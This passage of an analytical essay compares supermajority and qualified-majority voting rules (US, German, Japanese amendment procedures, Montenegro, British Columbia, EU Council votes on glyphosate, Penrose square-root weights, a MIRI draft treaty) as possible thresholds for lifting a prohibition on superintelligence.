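At a tolerance of 2%, the rule typically decided on day 11, when about 60% of the eventual voters had voted. This is good evidence that the rule saves time, but weaker evidence about people who never vote, because the test compares each early decision with the majority among accounts that had voted by the deadline. The calculation also takes the electorate to be just the highest turnout in the earlier half, 496 accounts. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a replay can't show whether voters would change their timing under the new rule.

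Several of the model's assumptions would fail for superintelligence. In the model, an official has to choose by a deadline, so at that point any lead is enough, even a single vote on a tiny turnout. A prohibition has no such deadline and can continue if nobody reaches the threshold. The model also assumes that each day of delay does a known, constant amount of harm. Supporters of superintelligence think delay causes deaths and opponents think it prevents them, so they would disagree about whether delay is harmful at all.

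In the model, wrongly accepting a proposal is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, and higher stakes raise the required lead surprisingly little. Starting from the values in one of the paper's examples, making the stakes a million times larger raises the required lead by only a little over half. This is because the model assumes that the majority is never wrong and that voters never change their minds, so the official can err only by misjudging what the majority wants today. A version for superintelligence would need a default of prohibition and a threshold that did not fall with time, and those changes would remove most of the calculation that makes the rule optimal.

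## Two-thirds amendment rules and other supermajorities

Under Taiwan's rule, 51% of the vote is enough if turnout is high. A supermajority requirement rules out a narrow win at any turnout, so it is the most literal way to put a number on "strong" public buy-in. The best-known supermajority is two-thirds, which many countries require to change their constitutions, though mostly in parliamentary votes rather than referendums.

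### The American, German and Japanese rules

Article V of the US constitution separates proposing an amendment from ratifying it. Congress can propose one by a two-thirds vote in each house. The legislatures of two-thirds of the states (34 of 50) can also make Congress call a convention to propose amendments, though they have never done so. Three-quarters of the states (38) must then ratify the amendment, in their legislatures or in special conventions, whichever Congress chooses. No amendment can take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent.

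This procedure has produced 27 amendments in 235 years, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *What if the framers got something critical wrong?* (2023). Ratification can be the harder stage. In 1972 Congress passed the Equal Rights Amendment by far more than the required two-thirds. It would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex, but only 35 states ratified it before the deadline, three too few. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg points out in *Counting the Many* that seven more votes in three state senates would have been enough. Any 13 states can block an amendment, and the 13 smallest have only about 4% of the population. But an amendment without a deadline can be ratified much later. One on congressional pay took effect in 1992, 203 years after Congress proposed it.

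Americans have also used article V to impose a prohibition and then lift it. The 18th Amendment banned the production and sale of alcoholic drinks from 1920, and the 21st repealed the ban in 1933. Supporters of repeal distrusted the state legislatures, where temperance campaigners had a lot of influence, so Congress sent the amendment to state conventions instead. Voters elected the delegates, most of whom had declared their position beforehand, so the process worked much like a series of state referendums. About 73% of the votes went to delegates who favoured repeal, and ratification took less than ten months. A prohibition on superintelligence protected by the same amendment rules would last only as long as a substantial minority still wanted it.

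Dixon and Holden (2009), in *Amending the Constitution*, argue that the two-thirds requirement in Congress has become stricter without any change to its text, because both houses have grown. Suppose each senator independently has a 60% chance of supporting an amendment. The chance of reaching two-thirds is about 23% with 26 senators, as in 1790, but about 9% with 100, because the share in favor varies less in a larger group. Real senators vote in parties, which weakens the effect. In a referendum with millions of voters, this random variation is negligible, so a proposal with 60% support will practically never reach two-thirds.

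Germany's rule is simpler. Under article 79 of the Basic Law, the country's constitution, an amendment must expressly change the text and needs two-thirds of all members of the Bundestag, the elected lower house, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. No referendum is needed. The article's third paragraph, which Germans call the eternity clause, protects some principles from amendment by any majority, including human dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the division of the country into states.

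Outside that core, Germany has amended the Basic Law more than 60 times since 1949, usually because the large parties agreed. In the February 2025 election, the far-right AfD and the Left party together won just over a third of the seats, enough to block amendments. Before the new Bundestag met, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats recalled the old one to loosen the constitution's limits on borrowing. The Greens supplied the missing votes in return for €100 billion for climate spending, and the amendment passed with about 20 votes to spare.

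An eternity clause would be the strongest protection for a prohibition on superintelligence, but it would contradict FLI's statement, which sets conditions for lifting the prohibition. It would be more useful for protecting the threshold, because a government that couldn't reach two-thirds might otherwise try to change the requirement first.

Article 96 of Japan's constitution requires two-thirds of all members of each house of parliament to propose an amendment, and then a majority of the votes in a referendum, with no minimum turnout. In 2013, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe suggested lowering the two-thirds to a simple majority as a first step. He dropped the idea after criticism, some of it from people who shared his other aims.

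Japan has never amended its constitution, which took effect in 1947. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and its ally, the Japan Innovation Party, won far more than two-thirds of the lower house in February 2026 but lack even a majority in the upper house, as Jiji Press's *Japan Constitution at Critical Juncture 80 Years On* (2026) explains. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants to have a proposal "in sight" by her party's convention in February 2027. The parties have made the most progress on a clause about emergency powers, according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026). Even the two ruling parties disagree on article 9, which renounces war and forbids armed forces. The LDP would keep the wording and add a mention of the Self-Defense Forces, while its ally would delete the paragraph that forbids armed forces.

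In November 2026 Tsuneo Kitamura, an LDP member of the upper house, called it "extremely abnormal" that voters had not yet had a say, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026). They might well say no, since voters broadly support the country's military buildup but disagree with the ruling party about the need to amend article 9, according to Sakaiya's *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* (2026).

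The buildup has been possible because governments reinterpreted article 9 instead of amending it. Japan has had the Self-Defense Forces since 1954, and in 2014 Abe's cabinet decided that the article allowed them to help defend allies. A government that couldn't lift a prohibition on superintelligence could likewise interpret the definition of superintelligence so that each new system fell just short of it.

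### From legislators to voters

None of these countries requires two-thirds of its voters to approve anything. Of the three, only Japan holds a referendum on every amendment, and a bare majority is enough to pass it. Requiring two-thirds in a popular vote on superintelligence would therefore go further than their two-thirds amendment rules.

Going from two-thirds of legislators to two-thirds of voters would be a large step, partly because elections exaggerate majorities. In 2017 Japan's governing coalition won about 46% of the party-list vote and 67% of the seats in the lower house. Legislators can also bargain, as the German Greens did when they won concessions in return for their votes. A voter who would accept superintelligence under one more condition can only vote no.

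A few US states require a supermajority of voters to amend their constitutions. New Hampshire requires two-thirds. Florida has required 60% since 2006, when voters adopted that rule with 57.8% of the vote. In 2024, a proposal to protect abortion rights in Florida failed with 57%.

### Montenegro's 55%

In 2006 Montenegro, with a population of about 620,000, voted on leaving its union with Serbia. Existing law required only a simple majority and a turnout of 50%. The government, which wanted independence, was satisfied with that rule. The parties that wanted to keep the union preferred to require a majority of the whole electorate, and they threatened a boycott. The European Union feared a disputed result, so it sent a Slovak diplomat, Miroslav Lajčák, to find a compromise. He proposed requiring 55% of the votes and a turnout above 50%, a rule that Qvortrup and Trueblood list among their examples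 of supermajorities. The 55% figure was chosen because both sides could accept it, not because of any theory, and parliament adopted it unanimously.

On 21 May, 230,661 people voted for independence and 184,954 against. The yes vote was 55.5% on a turnout of 86.5%, about 2,070 votes above the threshold. Counting spoiled ballots in the total would have removed nearly all of that margin, and fewer than 4,000 extra no votes would have defeated independence.

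The turnout quorum did not cause a boycott, as it had in Italy. Opponents needed only 45% of the vote to win, so they had a good reason to take part. But the 55% threshold created another danger, which diplomats called the grey zone. If yes had won between 50% and 55%, the government would have had to tell voters that independence had failed despite winning a majority.

The unionist leaders alleged irregularities, demanded a recount and at first refused to recognise the result. The referendum commission rejected their complaints, and Serbia recognised the new state within a month. The unionists could hardly object to the threshold, since they had voted for it in parliament. Parties that had opposed independence shared power after 2020 but did not try to reverse it.

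### British Columbia's 60%

In 2004 Premier Gordon Campbell's government in British Columbia, Canada, set up a citizens' assembly to consider a new voting system. The government alone decided that any change would need 60% of the vote in a referendum and a majority in 60% of the 79 electoral districts. It argued that a change to the rules of democracy should have broad support. In 2001 Campbell's party had won 77 of the 79 seats with 57.6% of the vote, less than the share it later required in the referendum.

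The assembly's 160 members, whom organisers chose almost at random, spent six weekends learning about electoral systems and then held public hearings. After six more weekends of discussion, they recommended the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in larger districts with several seats. On 17 May 2005 the proposal won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7% of the vote, so it failed.

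Supporters were angry that a 15-point lead counted as a defeat. The government kept the old system but conceded that the result was too close to ignore and promised another referendum under the same thresholds. In that referendum, held in May 2009, support fell to 39%. A third vote on proportional representation, in 2018, required only a simple majority, and about 39% again voted for change.

A defender of the 60% rule can argue that it saved the province from a reform that voters didn't firmly want. In 2005, many people knew little about the proposed system and trusted the assembly. By 2009, they had seen maps of the new districts and heard a well-funded campaign against the system. But the later votes don't show what people would have thought after using it. New Zealand adopted proportional representation in 1993 with only 53.9% of the vote, and in 2011, after five elections under it, 57.8%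 voted to keep it.

Either country could have reversed its decision, so neither faced the problem of permanence that superintelligence would raise. If a simple majority in 2005 had been enough to authorise something permanent, the 61% who voted no in 2009 would have been stuck with it. The 60% threshold stopped the proposal in 2005 by 2.3 percentage points. Support then fell by almost 19 points in four years, so 60% would be a thin safety margin for an irreversible decision.

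### Why two-thirds?

Constitutions now use two-thirds thresholds to make agreement harder, but the Catholic Church adopted one to make agreement easier. Since 1179 it has usually required two-thirds of the cardinals to agree on a pope. In *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, a New Republic review of Schwartzberg's book, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule recounts that the church had hoped for unanimity, with the Holy Spirit guiding every elector to the right man, but came to accept that some might err and hold out.

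The best mathematical argument for a number near two-thirds comes from *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Econometrica, 1988), by the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff. They wanted to prevent voting cycles, which can occur when voters choose among more than two options, such as keeping a prohibition on superintelligence, allowing one supervised project, and allowing anyone to build it.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
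|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Prohibition | One project | Anyone |
| Ben | One project | Anyone | Prohibition |
| Clara | Anyone | Prohibition | One project |

Of the three voters, two prefer prohibition to allowing one project to build superintelligence, two prefer allowing one project to allowing anyone, and two prefer allowing anyone to prohibition. Whatever the group decides, a majority would rather have something else, so the outcome depends on who sets the order of the votes.

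Requiring more than two-thirds would break this cycle, since no option has that much support against another, but cycles could still occur with more options. *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* (MacIver, 2017) shows that ruling out every cycle among *N* options takes a threshold of 1 − 1/*N*, which is 90% for ten options. No fixed supermajority short of unanimity prevents cycles for every possible set of opinions.

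Caplin and Nalebuff got a much lower figure by restricting the opinions voters can hold. In their model, each option is a point in a space with *n* dimensions, one for each issue, such as how much proof of safety to demand or how widely to share the profits. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever option lies closer to it.

Take any two options, X and Y. A straight line (or a flat plane, with more issues) separates the voters who prefer X from those who prefer Y. Now consider the mean voter, an imaginary person whose ideal point is the average of everyone's. If the mean voter prefers Y, then the supporters of X all lie on the far side of a line that leaves the average point out. When ideal points fill a convex region evenly, meaning a region without holes or dents, the largest share of voters that can lie there is

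1 − (*n*/(*n* + 1))*ⁿ*.

With two issues and a triangular region, the worst case is a line through the average point, parallel to one side. This line cuts off a smaller triangle with two-thirds of the original height, and so four-ninths of the area. X can win at most the other five-ninths, or 55.6%, against the mean voter's wishes.

| Number of issues | Largest share that can disagree with the mean voter |
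|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 55.6% |
| 3 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 61.4% |
| No limit | 63.2% |

The last figure is 1 − 1/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718, and rounding it up gives the 64% in the title. If at least 64% of voters prefer X to Y, the mean voter must prefer X. The mean voter has consistent preferences and can't rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, so 64% majorities can't either. No option can win 64% of the vote against the mean voter's ideal.

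The 63.2% limit also holds when voters are spread unevenly across the region, provided they are most numerous near some central point and thin out towards the edges at a steady or increasing rate. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) extended the result to a wider range of distributions, including the bell curve. The extended result does not cover a public split into two camps with few people in between, and opinion on superintelligence could easily be split that way.

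Coggins and Perali (1998), in *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, found that the Venetian republic used a threshold that agrees with the formula. From 1268, the doge, its head of state, needed the votes of 25 of the 41 electors, or 61%. The Venetians were choosing among several candidates, the kind of decision the theorem covers.

A yes-or-no vote can't produce a cycle, so the theorem gives no reason to require 64% in a referendum on superintelligence. It might help an assembly that had to choose among many versions of a safety law. The theorem also has no bearing on catastrophic risk, because its threshold would be the same however much harm a wrong decision caused. A separate calculation, based on the value of being able to wait, also gives about 64%, but from different assumptions.

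### Schwartzberg's objections

Schwartzberg argues that supermajority rules are a poor remedy for the faults of majority rule. She says people count votes because they respect each person's judgment, and equal respect means giving every judgment the same weight. When 57.7% of British Columbians voted for a new electoral system and the 42.3% who opposed it prevailed, the rule treated the smaller group's judgment as better. Formally, a supermajority rule violates the neutrality condition in May's theorem because it favors the status quo.

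Defenders reply that anyone might end up in the protected minority. Vermeule, following Schwartzberg, doubts this because it is usually clear beforehand whom a supermajority rule will help, and often it is the people already doing well. In the US Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes, and opponents long used an earlier, stricter version of this rule to block civil rights laws.

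A supermajority rule protects a vulnerable minority only if the status quo already does. In 2008 Californians banned same-sex marriage in their constitution with 52.3% of the vote. A two-thirds rule would have stopped them. But about 63% voted to remove the ban in 2024, so a two-thirds rule then would have kept it in place.

Schwartzberg also objects that nobody can justify a particular number. The arguments for a supermajority (stability, consensus, protection of minorities) support three-fifths just as well as two-thirds or three-quarters. Supporters of a proposal that fails with 62% of the vote can ask why the threshold wasn't 60%.

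Qvortrup and Trueblood accept that the arguments don't establish a specific threshold, but they think supermajorities are still necessary in binding constitutional referendums because these differ from elections in two ways. A government that breaks its promises can lose the next election, but nobody is accountable for a referendum in this way, and its result usually stands for a long time. An election can also produce a coalition or a divided parliament, which forces the sides to deal with each other, while a 51% yes vote in a referendum gives one side everything. Requiring broader agreement gives the losers more reason to accept the result.

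The irreversibility argument is weaker for ordinary referendums than Qvortrup and Trueblood suggest, since British Columbia voted again after four years. It is far stronger for superintelligence, but only as a reason to set a higher threshold for lifting the prohibition.

One proposed test for choosing a threshold is whether it gives every group equal standing. This is useful for votes on language rights, where a high threshold could keep a minority in an unfair position. It offers little help in choosing between 60% and 67% for a vote on superintelligence, where the main danger is the same for every group.

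Qvortrup and Trueblood argue, more usefully, that any numerical threshold is better than none, because they consider a dispute over what counts as a majority far more dangerous than a proposal missing a known threshold. Quebec rejected independence in 1995 by about 54,000 votes. Canada's Clarity Act of 2000 then made negotiations on secession depend on a "clear majority" without giving a figure, and left the House of Commons to judge after the vote whether the majority was clear. Requiring "strong public buy-in" for superintelligence without a figure would invite the same dispute.

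Schwartzberg's question about the number should therefore be answered by pointing to how the number is chosen. Legislators can't prove that 18 is the right voting age either, but they can set it before they know whom it will help. Montenegro's 55% threshold was no better founded than British Columbia's 60%, but its opponents had agreed to it. Negotiations over a threshold for approving superintelligence would need to include both supporters and opponents.

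Schwartzberg prefers delaying majority decisions to requiring supermajorities. Her "complex majoritarianism" includes amending a constitution by two majority votes in the legislature, some time apart, followed by ratification. The legal scholar Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, objects that this reintroduces the bias towards the status quo. He is right about the bias, but a delay works differently from a higher threshold. Two simple-majority votes four years apart would have rejected British Columbia's reform, as the 60% rule did, without letting 42% of voters block the other 58% in a single vote. They would also have passed a reform with steady support of 55%. For superintelligence, the second vote would have to come before anyone started building it.

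Another way to remove the bias is to require the same supermajority for either answer. Goodin and List (2003) point out in *Special Majorities Rationalized* that this often produces no verdict, which would leave the default in place.

### Who would hold the blocking third

Under a two-thirds rule, just over a third of those who vote can block a proposal, and they make up an even smaller share of the electorate. The table assumes 60% turnout.

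| Share of votes required | Yes votes needed to match each no vote | Blocking minority, share of electorate |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 | 27% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 24% |
| Two-thirds | 2 | 20% |
| Three-quarters | 3 | 15% |

Under a two-thirds rule, about 52 million people could block a proposal in a vote as large as the 2024 American presidential election. If the proposal were to lift a prohibition on superintelligence, they wouldn't need to share a reason for opposing it. Some would fear extinction and others the loss of their jobs. Religious voters might object to building superintelligence at all, and many people might distrust the companies or the government that called the vote. These opponents would be hard to bargain with, because a concession to some of them, such as stronger safety rules, may do nothing for others, such as translators who expect to lose their work.

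If the vote were instead on whether to prohibit superintelligence, a third of voters could block the prohibition. AI companies and their investors, who have far more money than their opponents, would then have to persuade only one voter in three. A foreign government could exploit either version of the vote. If it wanted to hold back an American project, for example, it could aim its propaganda at a third of American voters rather than half.

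A two-thirds rule also changes whose opinion decides the result. If all voters are lined up from the most to the least enthusiastic about superintelligence, a proposal needs the support of the voter in the middle to pass under simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, it needs the support of the voter two-thirds of the way along, who is more sceptical than most of the public. *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek, 2012) finds a similar shift in power from the median voter to more extreme ones, in a model where a committee keeps voting until one of two options reaches the required supermajority.

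In Kwiek's model, delay leaves people worse off, which puts pressure on them to give way. But if prohibition were the default, opponents of superintelligence would get what they want during a deadlock, so they would have little reason to compromise. Supporters would have to persuade them, perhaps with better evidence of safety, or wait until younger voters had replaced enough of them.

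## The European Union's qualified majority

Most European Union laws need the approval of the Council, where one minister represents each of the 27 member states. Like the Swiss double majority, the Council's usual rule counts each vote twice, once by state and once by population. A worldwide decision on superintelligence might well use a rule like this, because 193 governments are much easier to assemble than eight billion voters.

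### Fifteen states and 65% of the people

Article 16(4) of the Treaty on European Union requires a yes from at least 55% of the member states, currently 15, that together hold at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a no. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, it takes at least four states to block a proposal on population alone, so if three or fewer are opposed, the proposal passes even when the others hold less than 65%.

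The first requirement rises to 72% of the states, or 20 of them, when the proposal doesn't come from the European Commission (the EU's executive) or the EU's foreign-policy chief. The Commission is supposed to act for the EU as a whole, so its proposals have in theory already passed one test. A rule for superintelligence could likewise set a lower threshold for proposals that an independent scientific body had endorsed.

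*Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (Council of the European Union, 2025) gives the population figures for 2026, which show why the EU wanted both counts. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland have 66% of the EU's population, so these five governments could make law for all 27 if only population counted. If only the number of states counted, the 15 smallest could do so with under 14% of the population.

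Having two counts also creates two ways to block a proposal. The 13 smallest states can do it with less than 10% of the population, because only 14 states are then left to support it. Germany, France and Italy have 47% of the population but can't block a proposal alone, because a blocking minority on the population count needs at least four states. Adding Malta, with 574,250 inhabitants, is enough. According to the Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers*, the four-state condition exists to keep a few populous states from preventing a decision, but it evidently doesn't make blocking very hard for them.

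Under the Ioannina compromise, a group of states too small to block a decision can still have the vote postponed while the Council looks for a solution "within a reasonable time", according to CVCE, an archive on European integration. The group needs 55% of the population required for a blocking minority, or about 19% of the EU's total. Germany, with 18.5%, just misses this threshold on its own. A right to delay might suit a vote on superintelligence, since a worried minority could use the time to gather evidence without being able to block approval indefinitely.

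### A vote that neither side won

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in the most widely used weedkillers. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, but the EU's food-safety and chemicals agencies disagreed. Its EU approval was due to expire on 15 December 2023, and the Commission proposed renewing it for ten years. Member states' representatives voted on the proposal in October and again, in an appeal committee, on 16 November. Both votes required a qualified majority. The table gives the November result, using 2026 populations.

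| Position | States | Population | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 17 | 189.6 million | 41.9% |
| Abstained (Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Bulgaria, Malta) | 7 | 248.9 million | 55.0% |
| Against (Austria, Croatia, Luxembourg) | 3 | 13.7 million | 3.0% |

The 17 states were enough for the first count, but their combined population was 104 million short of the 293.9 million needed for the second. Any two of Germany, France and Italy could have closed the gap by voting yes. Italy had voted yes in October, but the 18 states in favor of renewal then held only 55% of the population, according to figures in Food Ingredients First's *EU glyphosate reauthorization faces roadblock as key countries abstain from vote* (2023).

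Rejecting the proposal also took a qualified majority, and only three governments voted to reject it, so the abstentions counted against both approval and rejection. The Commission then renewed glyphosate's approval until December 2033. The European Commission (2023) explained that EU law "obliges the Commission to adopt an Implementing Regulation" when there is no qualified majority either way. This requires the Commission to decide, but it can decide to refuse. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years* (2023), the Commission's spokesmen conceded that changing the proposal was legally possible, but said that there was no compromise text and no time left before the deadline.

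Governments had deadlocked over shorter extensions in 2016 and 2022, and each time the Commission granted the extension. In 2017 it tried harder to win them over by cutting the proposed term from ten years to five, and the renewal passed with 18 of the then 28 states and 65.71% of the population (European Commission's *Summary Report* (2017)). Germany supplied about 16 of those percentage points, so the qualified majority depended on its vote. Its agriculture minister, Christian Schmidt, had the vote cast in favour despite the environment minister's objection, and Chancellor Angela Merkel publicly rebuked him afterwards.

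Genetically modified crops show the same pattern. Since the present authorisation rules took effect in 2004, governments have routinely failed to reach a qualified majority for or against a crop, and the Commission has approved dozens for import on its own. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed letting a company grow a maize called 1507 in Europe, and five supported it. Under the weighted votes then in use, those 19 were too few to reject the maize, so the Commission could have approved it anyway. It did not, and in 2015 the EU let each state ban such crops on its own territory, which 17 did. National bans would not work for superintelligence, because a ban in Austria wouldn't protect Austrians from a system built somewhere else.

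A higher percentage would not have helped the opponents in any of these votes. If the population requirement had been 75% instead of 65%, the Commission would still have renewed glyphosate, and it would have decided alone more often. If the default had been that an approval lapses unless a qualified majority renews it, the November vote would have taken glyphosate off the market.

The treatment of abstentions mattered almost as much. In 2017 the Commission proposed ignoring them in the appeal committee. The change never became law, but under it the glyphosate renewal would have passed with the support of 17 of the 20 voting states and 93% of their population.

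A rule setting a threshold for superintelligence would need to state that the prohibition continues after a failed vote and that no official can lift it alone. Otherwise, the power to decide may pass to whoever runs the agency in charge. The EU can tolerate this gap for a weedkiller because the approval can be reviewed at any time, as the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2660* (2023) notes, and a government that dislikes the result can restrict individual products at home.

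### Penrose's square-root law

In 1946 the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose argued that a country with four times as many people as another should have only twice as much power in a council.

He measured a voter's influence by the chance that their vote decides the result. Suppose a country has *N* voters and each is equally likely to say yes or no, independently of the others. One person's vote matters only when everyone else splits evenly, and the chance of that is roughly

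√(2/(π*N*)).

If everyone votes yes or no at random, a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote is about 1 in 1,250 in a country with a million voters and about 1 in 2,500 in a country with four million. Quadrupling the electorate therefore halves each person's influence on their own government, so the government's chance of deciding the result in the council has to double to compensate. This means that everyone has equal influence if each country's power in the council is proportional to the square root of its population. Germany has 145 times as many people as Malta, so it would need about 12 times Malta's power.

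Power in this sense differs from the number of votes a country holds. In the first years of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in its council, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one. Proposals from the Commission needed 12 of the 17. The other five countries' votes always added up to an even number, never 11, so Luxembourg's single vote never made a difference.

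Critics who follow Penrose say that the present rule errs in both directions. The population count gives the largest states too much power, the count of states gives the smallest too much, and those in the middle lose out. Two Polish researchers, Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski, proposed replacing both counts with one, in which each state's weight is the square root of its population. They set the threshold at

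½ × (1 + √(total population) / sum of the square roots),

because each state's power then matches its weight very closely. With the 2026 populations, this comes to 61.6%.

The choice between the two systems can change results. The governments that supported glyphosate in November 2023 would have had 54.3% of the square-root weights, so the renewal would still have failed. But in October, when Italy also supported it, they would have had 62.7%, and it would have passed.

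In 2007 Poland's government campaigned for voting weights based on the square root of each state's population, under the slogan "the square root or death". It settled for a delay to the double majority, which began in 2014. Until March 2017, any state could still insist on the older weighted votes.

Penrose's argument is weakest where it assumes that people vote as if they were tossing coins. Voters in the same country follow the same news and the same parties, so large countries rarely divide as evenly as the formula predicts. If opinion within countries moves together strongly enough, equal influence requires weights much closer to population. A disaster involving AI could move opinion in this way everywhere at once. Like Caplin and Nalebuff's 64%, the 61.6% figure does not depend on how dangerous a proposal is.

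### The same rule for 193 states

The EU's percentages are easy to apply to the members of the United Nations. UN projections for 2026 put the world's population at 8.30 billion, with 1.477 billion in India and 1.413 billion in China.

| | European Union | World |
|---|---|---|
| States needed | 15 of 27 | 107 of 193 |
| Population needed | 294 million | 5.4 billion |
| Share of the two largest states | 33.7% (Germany and France) | 34.8% (India and China) |
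| Smallest group that can block by number | 13 states with 9.6% of the population | 87 states with 2% to 3% |

India and China together are about 16 million people short of 35% of the world's population. The UN lists Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan separately from China, and adding their 31 million people would bring the two countries' share to 35.2%. This makes 35% a diplomatically bad place for a threshold, because whether India and China reached it would depend on which territories count as part of China.

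The four-state condition makes that argument somewhat less important. Whatever their exact share, India and China would need two partners to block by population. Nepal and Tuvalu would be enough, since Nepal's 30 million people would bring the group above 35% and Tuvalu would be the fourth state.

But the condition also has an alarming effect. If India, China and Pakistan opposed lifting a prohibition on superintelligence and every other government agreed to it, the prohibition would end. The three have 38% of the world's population, more than a blocking minority needs, but they couldn't block the decision because there are only three of them. The EU accepted this risk to keep its legislation moving. I would drop the condition for a decision that might be irreversible.

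The United States has 4.2% of the world's population, and with China the share is 21%. The two countries closest to building superintelligence therefore could not block a proposal by population, even together. That may be fair to everyone else, but neither government seems likely to accept it.

### A council of two

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would instead require consensus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put an Executive Council in charge of a worldwide halt, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could add others later. If it could not reach consensus on an active decision, nothing would change. Each member could also veto decisions of the technical body running the system day to day.

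The draft bans using more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train an AI system. It has no expiry date. The Executive Council can change the draft's articles by consensus alone, and a change takes effect as soon as the council agrees. The other countries can recommend amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them.

Scher and colleagues list some conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions. Researchers would have a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would agree that the methods work for superintelligence. There would be strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project would build the superintelligence. World leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. The paper's introduction quotes FLI's demand for "strong public buy-in", but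 these conditions don't include public approval. The article on amendments doesn't include any of the conditions, so the two governments could legally end the halt whenever they both wanted to.

Requiring consensus between rivals therefore gives good protection while the United States and China distrust each other, since neither can loosen the rules to suit itself. But it would become a very low bar if both came to believe that they could build superintelligence safely and share the profits, because two governments would then decide for the whole world.

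The default could also weaken over time, because the rules may have to tighten, and that requires consensus just as relaxing them does. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year, according to estimates that Scher and colleagues cite. The draft would ban the research behind this trend, but if the trend continued in secret for two years, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what used to take nine times as much computing. The head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless both governments approved.

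Exemptions, by contrast, stand unless a council member vetoes them. The technical body may authorise a training run above the limit, for example for medical technology, if its head considers the run safe. A government that wasn't paying attention could let through a system it would not have voted for.

A country can leave the agreement with 12 months' notice. It would first have to give up or disable its large collections of AI chips, and the remaining members could still attack its facilities if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that this would be hard to enforce and point to North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built its weapons despite sanctions. Enforcement would be far harder against the United States or China, so the veto protects the halt only as long as both want to stay in the agreement.

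### Deadlock, holdouts and legitimacy

The EU keeps unanimity, which gives every state a veto, for a few sensitive areas, including most foreign policy and taxation, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting system*. Unanimity becomes less likely as the number of governments grows. If each one independently had an 80% chance of supporting a proposal, two would agree 64% of the time and five 33% of the time, but all 27 only about once in 400 attempts. Real governments influence each other, so these figures exaggerate the problem, but they explain why Scher and colleagues want to limit the number of parties that must approve changes.

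When approval must be unanimous, any government can sell its veto, which is a problem even for people who want superintelligence to stay prohibited and may welcome deadlock over lifting the ban. In December 2023 Hungary blocked €50 billion of EU aid for Ukraine while it was arguing with the Commission over its own funds, and it gave way seven weeks later under heavy pressure. A small country with a veto over superintelligence could ask for much more, and AI companies could afford to pay. Under a qualified majority each yes vote is worth less, although the last few needed may still be expensive.

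Governments also look for ways around a veto. In December 2025 the EU froze Russian state assets indefinitely under an emergency clause that requires only a qualified majority, so that Hungary could not undo the freeze. Hungary called this unlawful. A treaty on superintelligence would need to specify which voting rule applies to each decision, or its members would choose whichever rule produced the result they wanted.

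The qualified majority rule itself needed unanimous approval, because it was part of the Treaty of Lisbon, which every member state had to ratify. Ireland, with less than 1% of the EU's population, rejected the treaty in a June 2008 referendum by 53.4% to 46.6%. The other governments offered it guarantees on taxation, neutrality and abortion, and 67.1% voted yes in a second referendum in October 2009. Critics saw the second vote as a refusal to accept the first result. But Ireland was the only member state to hold a referendum on the treaty, so its veto gave the public more of a say there than anywhere else in the EU.

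Neither model does well on legitimacy by itself. Two governments agreeing on behalf of 21% of humanity can't claim to speak for the rest, and a qualified majority could approve superintelligence against the wishes of governments representing more than a third of the world. The United Nations Charter's amendment rule combines the two approaches by requiring the approval of two-thirds of all members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. A similar rule for superintelligence could require a qualified majority of the world's states and the consent of each country able to build it. Lifting the prohibition would then be very difficult, which is presumably what FLI's signatories want.

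Even so, governments would cast the votes, and their votes are unreliable evidence of what their citizens think. An Ipsos poll in six EU countries found 14% in favour of continuing to use glyphosate and 62% in favour of a ban, according to PAN Europe's *EU Member States do not agree on glyphosate renewal* (2023). PAN Europe campaigns against pesticides, and people answering a poll haven't read the safety assessments, but the gap is wide. Only three of 27 governments voted against renewal. Germany abstained, although its governing parties had promised in their coalition agreement to take glyphosate off the market by the end of 2023. China's government does not face competitive elections, so its consent would be even weaker evidence of what its citizens think.

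A treaty could narrow this gap by requiring each government to win a referendum at home before it votes yes. But the proposal could still pass with the backing of only about a third of those who voted, if yes won narrowly in countries with 65% of the world's voters and nobody elsewhere supported it. Each national referendum would need a threshold well above a simple majority for the combined result to count as strong public buy-in.

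## Brexit and the theory of irreversible votes

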